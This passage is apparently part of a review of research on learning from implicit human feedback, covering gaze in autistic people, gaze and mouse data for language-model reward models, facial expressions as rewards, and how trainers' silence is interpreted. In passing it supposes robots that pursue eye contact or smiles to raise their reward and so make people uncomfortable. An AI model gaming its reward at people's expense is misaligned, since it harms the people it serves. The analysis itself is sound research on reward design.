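Hadjikhani and colleagues (2017), in *Look Me in the Eyes*, found evidence that eye contact is uncomfortable for autistic people. They scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people watching videos of faces, both when participants could look wherever they liked and when a cross on the screen kept their gaze on the eyes. When they had to look at the eyes, the autistic participants showed unusually high activity in deep brain regions that process faces quickly, including the amygdala. The researchers suggest that autistic people may avoid eyes to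 reduce excessive arousal, and they warn that therapies that force eye contact could cause anxiety.

Brain activity is only indirect evidence of discomfort, since the amygdala responds to many things besides threats. First-hand accounts are more direct. Trevisan and colleagues (2017) collected online posts about eye contact by teenagers and adults who identified themselves as autistic. The posts mentioned unpleasant emotional and physical reactions, a feeling of being invaded, and sensory overload. People who find eye contact painful may be more likely to write about it, so these accounts cannot show how common the experience is.

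Moriuchi, Klin and Jones (2017), in *Mechanisms of Diminished Attention to Eyes in Autism*, studied 86 two-year-olds, some of them autistic, and reached the opposite conclusion. A visual cue drew each child's gaze to where a person's eyes were about to appear. If the autistic children found eyes unpleasant, they should have looked away sooner than the other children, but they did not. The researchers concluded that the autistic children were less sensitive to the social meaning of eyes, rather than avoiding them.

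Both sides could be right about the people they studied. A toddler who is indifferent to eyes may come to find eye contact stressful after years of pressure to make it, and autistic people may also differ from one another. Brain scans of adults and eye tracking of toddlers can't show which explanation applies to a particular person in front of a robot.

A machine should interpret eye contact differently depending on the explanation. If a person is indifferent to eyes, their eye contact carries little information about what they like, and the machine should use another signal. If they find eye contact unpleasant but make it because others expect it, more eye contact may mean more strain rather than more liking. A robot that sought eye contact to raise its score would then make them more uncomfortable. Someone who avoids people's eyes may still be quite happy to look at a robot, because its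 face is not human.

### Robots that fit a model to each autistic child

Some researchers have trained a robot on each child's reactions instead of using a fixed rule. Liu, Conn, Sarkar and Stone (2008), in *Online Affect Detection and Robot Behavior Adaptation for Intervention of Children with Autism*, tested this with six autistic children who played a basketball game with a robot. Sensors measured bodily signals such as heart activity and skin conductance. A therapist judged how much the child was enjoying the game, and the system learned which of that child's signals went with which judgements.

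During play, the robot then predicted how much each child liked the game and chose versions of it to match. Its predictions agreed with the therapist's judgements 81.1% of the time. The method can work for a child whose heart speeds up in distress because it does not assume that a faster heartbeat means enjoyment. But it depends on the therapist to tell enjoyment from distress. If the therapist consistently misread a child in the same way, the robot would learn the mistake and its measured accuracy would still be high.

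Rudovic and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement in Autism Therapy*, worked with 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13 in Japan and Serbia. They combined video, sound and bodily measurements from therapy sessions with a small humanoid robot. Their neural network learned some patterns from all the children and then adapted to each child, using background information such as scores from behavioural assessments. This reduces the data needed from any one child.

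The network's estimates of emotion and engagement agreed with those of human experts by about 60% on average, and were better than estimates from a network without the personal adaptation. The figure is an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings match, not how often the network was right. The experts rated the children by watching them, so they too could be wrong about a child whose behaviour meant something unusual.

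Both projects avoid applying one formula to everyone, as Robovie II did. They can do this because an adult supplied judgements for every child, whereas a robot in a shop or museum has no therapist to interpret each visitor's behaviour.

### Gaze as feedback for language models

Like robot designers before them, developers of language models have begun to study gaze because explicit feedback is scarce. Only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The usual training method relies on a reward model, a program that learns from people's past judgements to score replies. Researchers test it by having it score two replies and checking whether the one people preferred gets the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

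Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, gave reward models both the text and predictions of how long a reader would look at each word. Other programs, trained on earlier recordings of people reading, made these predictions from the text, so the study did not track anyone's eyes for this purpose.

Adding gaze information improved accuracy in every model tested. The table shows the result without it and the best result with it, on two collections of rated replies.

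| Base model | OASST1, without → with gaze | HelpSteer2, without → with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% |

These gains are useful, but they come from helping the reward model make better use of text it already has. The predicted gaze contains no information about how a particular person reacted. It depends only on the text, so it is the same for a reader who lingers over good writing and one who lingers over bad writing.

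In the choice experiments, people tended to look left first, and their gaze changed with the instructions. This contradicts the paper's claim that eye tracking, unlike ratings, is free of human biases.

A follow-up study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of replies and picked the better one. Readers spent longer per word on the worse replies and stopped on those words more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they go against the rule that longer looking means liking. One plausible reason is that clumsy or confusing sentences take longer to read.

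"Worse" here meant rated worse in the original dataset, regardless of what the 24 readers preferred. The researchers kept those ratings because developers would use them in training. Up to three people read each pair. To reduce individual differences, the researchers averaged gaze measurements across people who read the same text. Averaging gives a steadier signal, but it would also hide a reader whose gaze showed the opposite pattern.

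Chang and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary use, in which 59 online workers asked language models questions about topics they had chosen. The researchers recorded the workers' mouse movements and, through their webcams, their gaze. For 695 questions, the workers saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. A reward model that used only the text predicted their preference 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data to the basic text measurements raised this to 64%.

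Most of the improvement came from the mouse data. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. People have to move the mouse to scroll through a long reply, so its position shows how far they have read.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and another language model scored their replies out of ten before and after training. Training with mouse data raised the average score by 0.35 points, but adding gaze data cut the gain to 0.19. Gaze data without mouse data raised it by 0.11, about the same as using the text alone. The researchers suspect the system had learned from noise in the webcam measurements.

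In this study, people tended to spend more time on the reply they liked, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But Chang and colleagues looked mainly at time spent on a whole reply, whereas the earlier study measured time per word. A person may read a good reply quickly to the end, but give up on a bad one after reading two sentences slowly. The good reply then gets more time in total, even though the bad one gets more time per word. Whether longer looking suggests that a person likes or dislikes a reply therefore depends partly on which measurement the designer picks.

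Chang and colleagues found that some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the reply at all, but they used a single reward model for everyone. They tried adding an input that identified which of the five most active workers was reading, and dropped it because it did not improve the predictions. This is a weak test of whether readers signal in different ways, because it covered only five people and the model had fewer than 700 comparisons to learn from. If a worker spent longest on replies that annoyed them, the predictions for that worker would mostly have been among the 36% that were wrong.

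## Smiles and other facial expressions as reward

People sometimes smile when a computer frustrates them, and in one experiment nearly all the participants did. Several designers have written programs that name the expression on a person's face and look up its value in a fixed table. They relied on the fact that almost everyone would say a smile means something good, which makes it seem a safer signal than a stare.

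### Fixed tables from emotion to reward

The demonstration in *DQN-TAMER* used a simple table of this kind. A small robot car learned to get through a maze while a person watched, and a neural network sorted images of the person's face into eight categories. Happiness gave the car a reward of +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each gave it −1. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a similar table, with 1 for happiness and, for sadness, either 0, which gives the machine no encouragement, or −1, which discourages it.

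The car's network got the sign of the reward wrong about 15% of the time, and the car still learned the maze. If the errors are random, a smile of approval gives an average reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. But if someone smiles at the car's wrong turns, the same network would reward those turns with +0.70 on average, and a perfect network would reward them with +1. Better face recognition makes things worse for this person because the mistake is in the table that converts expressions into rewards.

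The maze setup limited the damage from misread smiles, because the algorithm also rewarded the car for reaching the exit and gradually reduced the weight of the human feedback towards zero. At the published rate, that weight halves after about 7,000 steps, so misread smiles would delay the car more than permanently misdirect it. A companion robot whose only aim is to please its owner has no second reward to correct these errors.

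Designers still use fixed tables. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, describe a robot that plays checkers and adjusts its own expression and the difficulty of the game. Its reward function is:

reward = ⅓ × (game score + 2 × emotion score)

emotion score = face value × (1 − e^(−number of skin conductance peaks))

The face value is +1 for a happy expression and −1 for an angry one. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, shows how strongly they are reacting but not whether they like what is happening. The game score is +1 when the person is losing and −1 when winning, which is meant to keep the game challenging.

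If a losing player smiles in exasperation and has three skin conductance peaks, the emotion score is 0.95 and the total reward is 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. The robot therefore receives almost the maximum reward for annoying the player, and the skin conductance reading increases the error. Chu and colleagues used this reward function to compare six learning algorithms on recordings of five people, but they did not test the table itself.

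### Smiling at a broken web form

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, compared acted and genuine frustration. For the acted version, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience to an on-screen character, which encouraged them to show their frustration in their faces and voices. Close to 90% did not smile.

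For the real version, 27 graduate students at MIT believed they were evaluating a web form. The form rejected the date for being in the wrong format, then the "About Me" section for being too short. The researchers had disabled copying, so students had to retype their text on each attempt. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. After a series of nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the program asked the students to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. It then showed them a video of a laughing baby and asked for a funny memory.

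Three students guessed the study's purpose, so the researchers discarded their frustration clips. Close to 90% of the others smiled while frustrated, although they reported significant frustration afterwards. A fixed table that scores a smile as +1 would have given the form +1 for nearly all of them.

Hoque and colleagues also trained software to distinguish frustrated, delighted and neutral expressions. Its accuracy averaged 82% on the acted clips but only 42% on the real ones, barely above the 38% it would have scored by always choosing the most common category. Software that learns from posed faces may do much worse on people who are not posing.

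The two groups were different people, and the students were talking about a recent embarrassment while the employees were recalling an old one, so the 90% figure may not apply elsewhere. The researchers suggest that the students smiled out of politeness or to cope, though each was alone in the room with a computer. They also cite an earlier study in which preschool children who failed at something gave more "true" smiles, with both cheeks and lips raised, than when they succeeded. So a designer cannot solve the problem by counting only smiles with raised cheeks.

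Most of these smiles were ambiguous rather than inverted, because the students also smiled when delighted. But a system that gives +1 for both kinds of smile rewards the broken form as much as the laughing baby.

### The timing of a smile

The two kinds of smile did differ in length and strength. Hoque and colleagues examined 34 smiles from the students' recordings, 20 from filling in the form and 14 from watching the video. The frustrated smiles lasted 7.5 seconds on average and the delighted ones 13.8 seconds. Delighted smiles were also stronger, averaging 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 compared with 47 for frustrated ones, and in some people they built up gradually.

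The researchers cut each smile into one-second pieces and measured how its strength changed. Their best program classified 92% of the smiles correctly, including every frustrated one. A version that averaged the measurements over the whole smile was right 85% of the time. Ten people who watched the clips without sound were right 69% of the time and recognised little more than half of the frustrated smiles.

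These figures are uncertain because they come from only 34 clips. The activities also differed. Someone watching a funny video can keep smiling for many seconds, whereas someone filling in a form has to go back to typing, so the program may partly have learned to tell watching from typing. A fairer test would compare pleasant and unpleasant moments within the same activity. Even so, a table that assigns a value to each image discards the timing.

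### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. The best-known sceptical review is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. It distinguishes reliability (how consistently people in a given emotional state make a given face) from specificity (how far that face is limited to that state). A reward table depends heavily on specificity, because the machine must infer the feeling from the smile. Barrett and colleagues conclude that expressions vary too much between cultures, situations and individuals for facial movements alone to identify an emotion.

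*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* studied Hadza people in northern Tanzania and found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. This second finding is about how people interpret expressions rather than how they make them, but it matters to any designer who hires people to label expressions.

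*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of reactions by people from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish the emotions those people reported. So faces do carry information about feelings, at least on average across many people. Sceptics may still be right that one person's expression is an unreliable guide to what that person feels, and a robot usually has to read one person.

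Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) set out a third view, appraisal theory, in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*. In this theory, parts of an expression come directly from a person's judgements about an event, such as whether it is new or gets in their way, rather than from a ready-made face for each emotion. If so, a designer could leave out the emotion label and link facial movements directly to how well an event turned out for the person.

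### Learning the meaning from known rewards

Yuchen Cui and colleagues took this approach in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their system learns what facial expressions mean instead of looking them up in a table. It learns in three steps, from situations where the researchers already know what the person wants.

1. People watch an agent whose rewards are known. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Each point changed the participant's pay by a dollar. The taxi switched at random between chasing passengers, roadblocks and cars, so there were plenty of good and bad events.
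2. A model learns to map reactions to those rewards. A neural network received measurements of facial muscles and head movements after each event, and learned to estimate which of the three events had happened. It had no information about the game.
3. The system uses the mapping where it does not know the rewards. It estimates from people's reactions which outcomes they want, and the agent acts on the estimate.

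The payments were an anchor, an assumption or a signal of known meaning that determines which behaviours count as positive. A fixed table also has an anchor, the designer's belief that smiles are good. The payments are a better anchor because few people want to lose five dollars. The researchers also told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, so nobody had a reason to fake or exaggerate them for the machine.

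Two of the researchers labelled the participants' gestures by hand. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but had no strong link with either kind of event. Cui and colleagues point out that this contradicts the assumption in several earlier systems, including the maze car, that a smile is always positive.

They tested the mapping in three ways, two of which used Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how well two rankings agree. A perfect match scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random guesses average 0. First, the model ranked the three taxi events from new footage of the same 17 people, and did significantly better than guessing. This is hard even for humans. When six of the researchers tried a similar task, they averaged 0.21, and only one of them, who scored 0.57, clearly beat chance.

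Next, the taxi learned live from ten new people. It did better than a taxi that moved at random in nine of the ten sessions. But according to the paper's appendix, the system became confident in only three sessions that passengers were the best outcome. The trials were informal and took place during the pandemic. The observers were unpaid friends of the researchers, so they had less reason to care how the taxi did.

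In the last test, fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm do a new task, sorting objects. The robot earned 2 points for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for anything else. The model, which had learned only from the taxi task, scored how positive people's reactions were. When the researchers averaged these scores across viewers, the resulting ranking of eight robot movements agreed well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70). This is good evidence that the mapping can carry over to another task, but weaker evidence about any one viewer, because the scores were averaged.

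### One mapping for people who react in opposite ways

Cui and colleagues trained one mapping for everyone. In an invented example, most people in the training data smile after 80% of good events and 20% of bad ones, while a minority does the reverse. Good and bad events are equally common, and the model's only input is whether the person smiled.

| Inverted share of the group | Shared model, typical person | Shared model, inverted person | Separate model for each person |
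|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% correct | 20% correct | 80% correct |
| 50% | 50% correct | 50% correct | 80% correct |

In the first row, 74% of all smiles follow good events, so the shared model counts every smile as a sign of a good event. In the second, the two groups cancel out and the model gives smiles no weight. Something similar may have happened with the taxi, where smiles were only weakly linked to events. Some people may have smiled at gains and others at losses, or smiles may have been uninformative in everyone. The published charts combine all the participants, so they don't show which explanation is right.

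A shared model can handle both groups if their expressions differ in some other way. For example, people who smile at losses may also shake their heads, or their smiles may fade sooner, as the frustrated students' smiles did. But if two people make exactly the same face for opposite reasons, the model gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them, however much data it has from other people.

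The framework allows a separate mapping for each person. Cui and colleagues expect personal mappings to work better, and warn that a shared one may mislead an agent about people who are poorly represented in the training data.

Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, trained a separate model for each of 26 people who had talked to a robot that failed three times in a row. The best models, using only the face, distinguished moments before the first failure from moments after it with 93.5% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the models detect reactions to failure. The researchers shuffled the video frames before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly identical frames could end up in both. The "after" frames also all came later in the session, when people may have looked different simply because they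 were tired.

Accuracy fell to 74% when the models learned only from reactions to the first failure and were tested on reactions to later ones. People's reactions change as failures accumulate, so even a personal model can become outdated. Liu and colleagues did not test their models on new people, so it is unclear how much better a personal model performs than a shared one.

Learning how one person's expressions map to their preferences also requires some events whose value to that person is already known. A robot waiter could collect a few examples by recording a customer's face when it brings the dish they ordered and when it brings the wrong one. A later section describes a brain-computer interface designed to work without such events.

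### How the situation changes the face

The same person's face may be easier to read in some circumstances than in others. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* tested this with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, of whom 498 provided usable data. The visitors trained a character in a Super Mario game by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told about half that their facial expressions would also count, though only the key presses did. Some also saw a leaderboard with the scores of friends or relatives training their own characters in the same room.

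The researchers then used a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether each key press was positive or negative. They tested it on people who were not in its training data, and random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| | Not told that expressions count | Told that expressions count |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

People who thought their expressions counted exaggerated them, which made their feedback partly explicit. The network was therefore least accurate in the situation most like ordinary life, where nobody has asked people to give feedback with their faces. Competition also made faces more expressive, but it gives people more to react to. A girl who has just overtaken her brother on the leaderboard may be smiling about that rather than about anything her character did.

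The researchers also simulated what the character would have learned from the predicted feedback instead of the key presses. In three of the four conditions, it did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, which had both the leaderboard and the instruction about expressions, it reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when every prediction was correct.

These recordings could help identify people with inverted signals, because each key press shows what the person thought when the camera filmed their face. Someone who regularly grinned while pressing the key for bad behaviour would stand out. But the study reported accuracy only as an average for each condition, so the 66% could come from faces that were all fairly hard to read, or from a mix of people whose expressions the network usually read correctly and people whose expressions it usually read as the opposite.

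## Human trainers whose silence means opposite things

The museum visitors who trained a Mario character had one key for good behaviour and another for bad, so the meaning of each press was clear. But people who train a machine this way often press neither key, some when the machine gets something wrong and others when it gets something right.

### Four ways to train a cartoon dog

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked students and amateur dog trainers to teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could press one key to reward the dog, another to punish it, or do nothing. Each dog started with no knowledge, not even that the three points on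 the left edge all required the same move. Trainers ended the training when they decided that the dog had learned the task or never would.

The researchers sorted the trainers by whether they responded to more or less than half of the correct moves, and to more or less than half of the wrong ones.

| Trainer's habit | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Number | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
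| Balanced | usually rewards | usually punishes | 93 | little |
| Reward-focused | usually rewards | usually silent | 125 | the move was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | usually silent | usually punishes | 6 | the move was right |
| Inactive | usually silent | usually silent | 3 | little |

The 2014 paper describes these 227 as participants, but the journal version, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), counts them as training sessions completed by 105 people. The six punishment-focused sessions may therefore come from fewer than six people.

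The large reward-focused group partly reflects where the researchers recruited. One source was a Facebook group for positive-reinforcement training, in which the owner gives a treat for the right behaviour and withholds it for the wrong one. When Loftin and colleagues ran the task on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced, 59 were reward-focused and 4 were punishment-focused. Trainers' habits did not differ significantly between a dog and a robot, or between a snake and an arrow.

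Silence meant "right" in about 1% of all these sessions (10 of 746). A program that treated every silence as a sign of a mistake would suit the reward-focused trainers, but with the few punishment-focused ones it would abandon moves they were happy with.

The usual way to avoid treating silence as either approval or disapproval is to score a reward as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0. A companion paper by the same team, *Learning Something from Nothing*, explains why this doesn't work. Zero is better than −1 but worse than +1, so the program can't tell whether to keep the move or try another.

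### The probability of silence

Loftin and colleagues instead treat each response, including silence, as evidence about which move the trainer wants. Their model has three steps.

1. The trainer judges whether the move was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε (epsilon), the error rate.
2. If she thinks the move was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ (mu-plus) and otherwise rewards it.
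3. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ (mu-minus) and otherwise punishes it.

The chance of silence therefore depends on whether the move was really correct:

P(silence after a correct move) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong move) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

In the first line, the trainer either recognises the correct move and withholds the reward, or mistakes it for a wrong one and withholds the punishment. The second line works the same way for a wrong move.

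Suppose the error rate is 0.1. A reward-focused trainer withholds rewards 10% of the time and punishments 90% of the time. After a correct move, the probability of silence is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. After a wrong move, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two habits swapped, the probability of silence is 0.82 after a correct move and 0.18 after a wrong one.

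| | Silence after a correct move | Silence after a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused trainer | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Punishment-focused trainer | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The dog has four possible moves, so each starts with a 25% chance of being correct. If the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing, the chance that left is correct falls to about 7% for the reward-focused trainer and rises to about 60% for the punishment-focused one. If a trainer withholds rewards and punishments equally often, silence is equally likely after a correct or an incorrect move, so the chance stays at 25%.

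The team's first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), makes this calculation after every move, separately for each of the twelve points where a rat can appear. It then chooses the most probable move. If a trainer presses several keys after one move, only the last press counts, which lets people correct a mistake. But the designer has to supply μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, and rarely knows a new user's habits.

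### How I-SABL works out a trainer's habit

The second algorithm, Inferring SABL or I-SABL, estimates the habit during training. It relies on the moves that explicit feedback has already settled.

For example, suppose a trainer has twice rewarded the dog for running left when a rat came from the left, so left is almost certainly correct for that rat. The dog had earlier tried the other three directions for the same rat, and the trainer did nothing each time, so this trainer tends to be silent after mistakes. If a rat then comes from the top, the dog runs right, and the trainer again does nothing, I-SABL can count that silence as evidence against running right, even though the trainer has not yet pressed a key for that rat.

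The algorithm starts from a random guess about the correct moves. It works out which values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would make the recorded responses likely under that guess, uses those values to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. This is a standard statistical method called expectation maximisation. For each rat position, the algorithm picks the move with the highest score:

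score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is the weight of an explicit response and β is the weight of a silence. The sign of β depends on the trainer's habit. If the trainer were known to be the reward-focused one from the example, each silence would count against a move about 70% as heavily as a punishment. If the trainer were known to be the punishment-focused one, each silence would count in the move's favour, about 70% as heavily as a reward.

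### Tests with real and simulated trainers

In the first user study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that add up feedback as numbers. One ignored silence and resembled TAMER, the key-press method from the first section. The other counted silence as zero. Of 126 people who signed up, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the correct move for all twelve rat positions in 53% of SABL sessions, against 17% with the program that ignored silence and 19% with the one that counted it as zero.

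This large improvement came from treating key presses as evidence about the correct move instead of as points to add up. SABL learned nothing from silence either, because the researchers had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value, 0.1.

The second study did test the interpretation of silence by comparing SABL with I-SABL. All 43 participants came from dog-training forums, and 26 finished at least one session. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the moves right, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This fits the explanation, since I-SABL can't infer a trainer's habit until explicit feedback has established whether some of the moves are right.

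SABL itself did much worse in the second study than in the first (23% against 53%), which the researchers attributed to the larger share of dog trainers. Trainers began with a reward-focused habit in 62 of 83 sessions in the second study, compared with 64 of 144 in the first. A program that ignores silence learns little from someone who is silent after every mistake. I-SABL's advantage would probably be smaller among people like the Mechanical Turk workers, who nearly always responded.

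Neither study had enough punishment-focused trainers to show how the algorithms would work for them, so the evidence on them comes from simulation. The researchers simulated trainers guiding an agent to a goal on a 15-by-15 grid and measured how many steps the algorithm took to identify what the trainer wanted.

| Simulated trainer | Correct habit supplied | Habit inferred (I-SABL) | Balanced habit assumed | Opposite habit assumed |
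|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | usually failed |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time, but the agent still learned. When the trainer was assumed to have the opposite habit, the agent failed to learn the correct behaviour in most runs, because it counted each silence after a mistake as approval. Silence here is an inverted signal, and the table compares the effects of discarding it and of trusting it.

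I-SABL also needed fewer explicit responses from the punishment-focused trainers, about 15 against 54 from the reward-focused ones, because punishment-focused trainers have less to respond to when an agent makes fewer mistakes. However, these figures make the method look better than it is, because the simulated trainers followed the model that the algorithm assumes.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) looked for a single reading of silence that would suit everybody. They showed 26 volunteers recorded games of Pac-Man and gave them one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. A program that learned from their responses did better when it counted silence as "good" than as "bad", even for volunteers whom the researchers had told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

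Counting silence as approval would have helped the program whatever the volunteers meant, because the experimenters had played the recorded games themselves and their moves were much better than random ones. A made-up data set that marked every move as good also beat one that marked every move as bad. The results therefore don't show that people mean "good" when they say nothing. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest fitting the interpretation to each teacher, since silence could mean "acceptable" from one person, "bad" from another and nothing from a third.

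### The keys as an anchor

I-SABL can infer what a trainer's silence means only because it assumes a fixed meaning for the two keys. In the worked example, a reward is nine times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, whichever habit the trainer has, because the ratio depends only on the error rate. The explicit keys therefore serve as a fixed reference, as the payments did in the taxi experiment.

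A trainer who swapped the reward and punishment keys would have an error rate above one half. I-SABL could represent such a trainer, but Loftin and colleagues fixed the error rate in advance and inferred only the two silence habits. The algorithm would therefore interpret this trainer's intended punishments as rewards, and would misinterpret the silences as a result.

Cederborg and colleagues use a similar setting, C, for the probability that a teacher's response is correct. A value of 1 describes a flawless teacher, 0.5 a random one, and 0 one who always gives the opposite of the right response. They set C to 0.7 for every teacher. If a teacher has pressed "correct" three more times than "bad" for some action, the program calculates a 93% chance that the action is good. For a teacher whose true value was 0.3, the same presses should give 7%.

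No one knows how many people reverse the keys. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average error rate of 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk groups. One volunteer admitted to "hitting the wrong buttons" at first. The 8.5% average could mean that everyone made occasional mistakes, or that most people made almost none and a few had the keys reversed for a whole session. For most systems with labelled buttons, it is reasonable to assume that people use the buttons as labelled. A later section describes a system given no signal of known meaning.

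### Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

Even people who use the keys as intended may reward an action on one occasion and punish it on another. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50. The positive end was for praise and treats, and the negative end was for scolding and a mild electric shock.

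The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. On its first two runs, it walked straight through the green squares for one group of workers, took a safe but roundabout route for another, and took the best route for a third. On its third and last run, it took the roundabout route for all three groups, and the researchers compared the workers' responses to the first step of that run.

| First two runs | Change on the last run | Mean response | Median response |
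|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | better | +9.8 | +24 |
| Roundabout route | none | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had done worse before, and to punish it otherwise. Models such as SABL are based on the assumption that feedback depends on the action and the trainer's goal, not on what the learner currently tends to do. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that this assumption is false.

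They propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the best route 10 (invented values). The roundabout route then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares, −4 for one that usually takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the roundabout route.

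The experiment fits this account only partly. Workers who had seen the roundabout route three times in a row should have been neutral about it, but they responded the most negatively, though not significantly more so than workers who saw the dog get worse. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve. The main result still holds, since workers responded in opposite ways to the same step depending on what came before it.

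A trainer who rewards only improvement stops responding once the learner does everything right, because no action then has a positive advantage. This silence means the task is finished, but it looks the same as a reward-focused trainer's silence, which means the learner has made a mistake.

Treating feedback as a fixed score can make a reward act as a punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot, giving it many quick rewards for staying still near a pink ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove forward. The single reward lowered the estimated value of staying still because it was smaller than the total the robot had learned to predict.

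Their own algorithm, COACH, avoids this by making any rewarded action more likely and any punished action less likely. One of the researchers used it to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. But COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer says nothing, so it learns nothing from a reward-focused trainer's silences. I-SABL does learn from these silences, but it assumes the trainer's standards stay the same while the learner improves.

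Changes in a trainer's standards may also explain some feedback that looks random. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plotted the responses of 50 people watching agents play three games and found that nearly identical behaviour received very different scores at different times. It treats this as inconsistency, which may be partly right, but people who expect more of an agent as it improves would produce a similar pattern.

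### Why teachers differ

*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two explanations of why people reward and punish a learner. They may be trying to strengthen a habit directly, or to tell the learner which behaviour they have in mind. The paper favours the second explanation, which would make silence easier to understand, because people who are communicating expect the listener to draw conclusions from what they leave out.

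Teachers also vary in how hard they think about the learner. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues found robust differences between participants, some of whom spontaneously worked out what the learner knew while others used less demanding methods. Silence from a teacher who has worked this out might well mean that the learner already knows something, but silence from the others may mean very little.

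Two careful teachers can also disagree about what counts as nearly right. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. Everyone gave partial credit for failed attempts, but they used different criteria. Nine people scored only by how many of the chosen cards belonged to the correct answer, seven only by how many of the rules the cards satisfied, and the other twenty by a combination of the two. A choice that included two of the right cards but broke every rule would score well with the first group and badly with the second.

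The researchers then built a formula for each person's scoring and used it to train a separate neural network. The networks found the right cards on between 3.2% and 100% of new boards. People who knew more about machine learning, or who had played Set before, did not produce significantly better networks. All 36 people wanted the robot to learn the same game, so the failures came from partial credit that did not lead the network to the answer, rather than from a mistake about anyone's goal.

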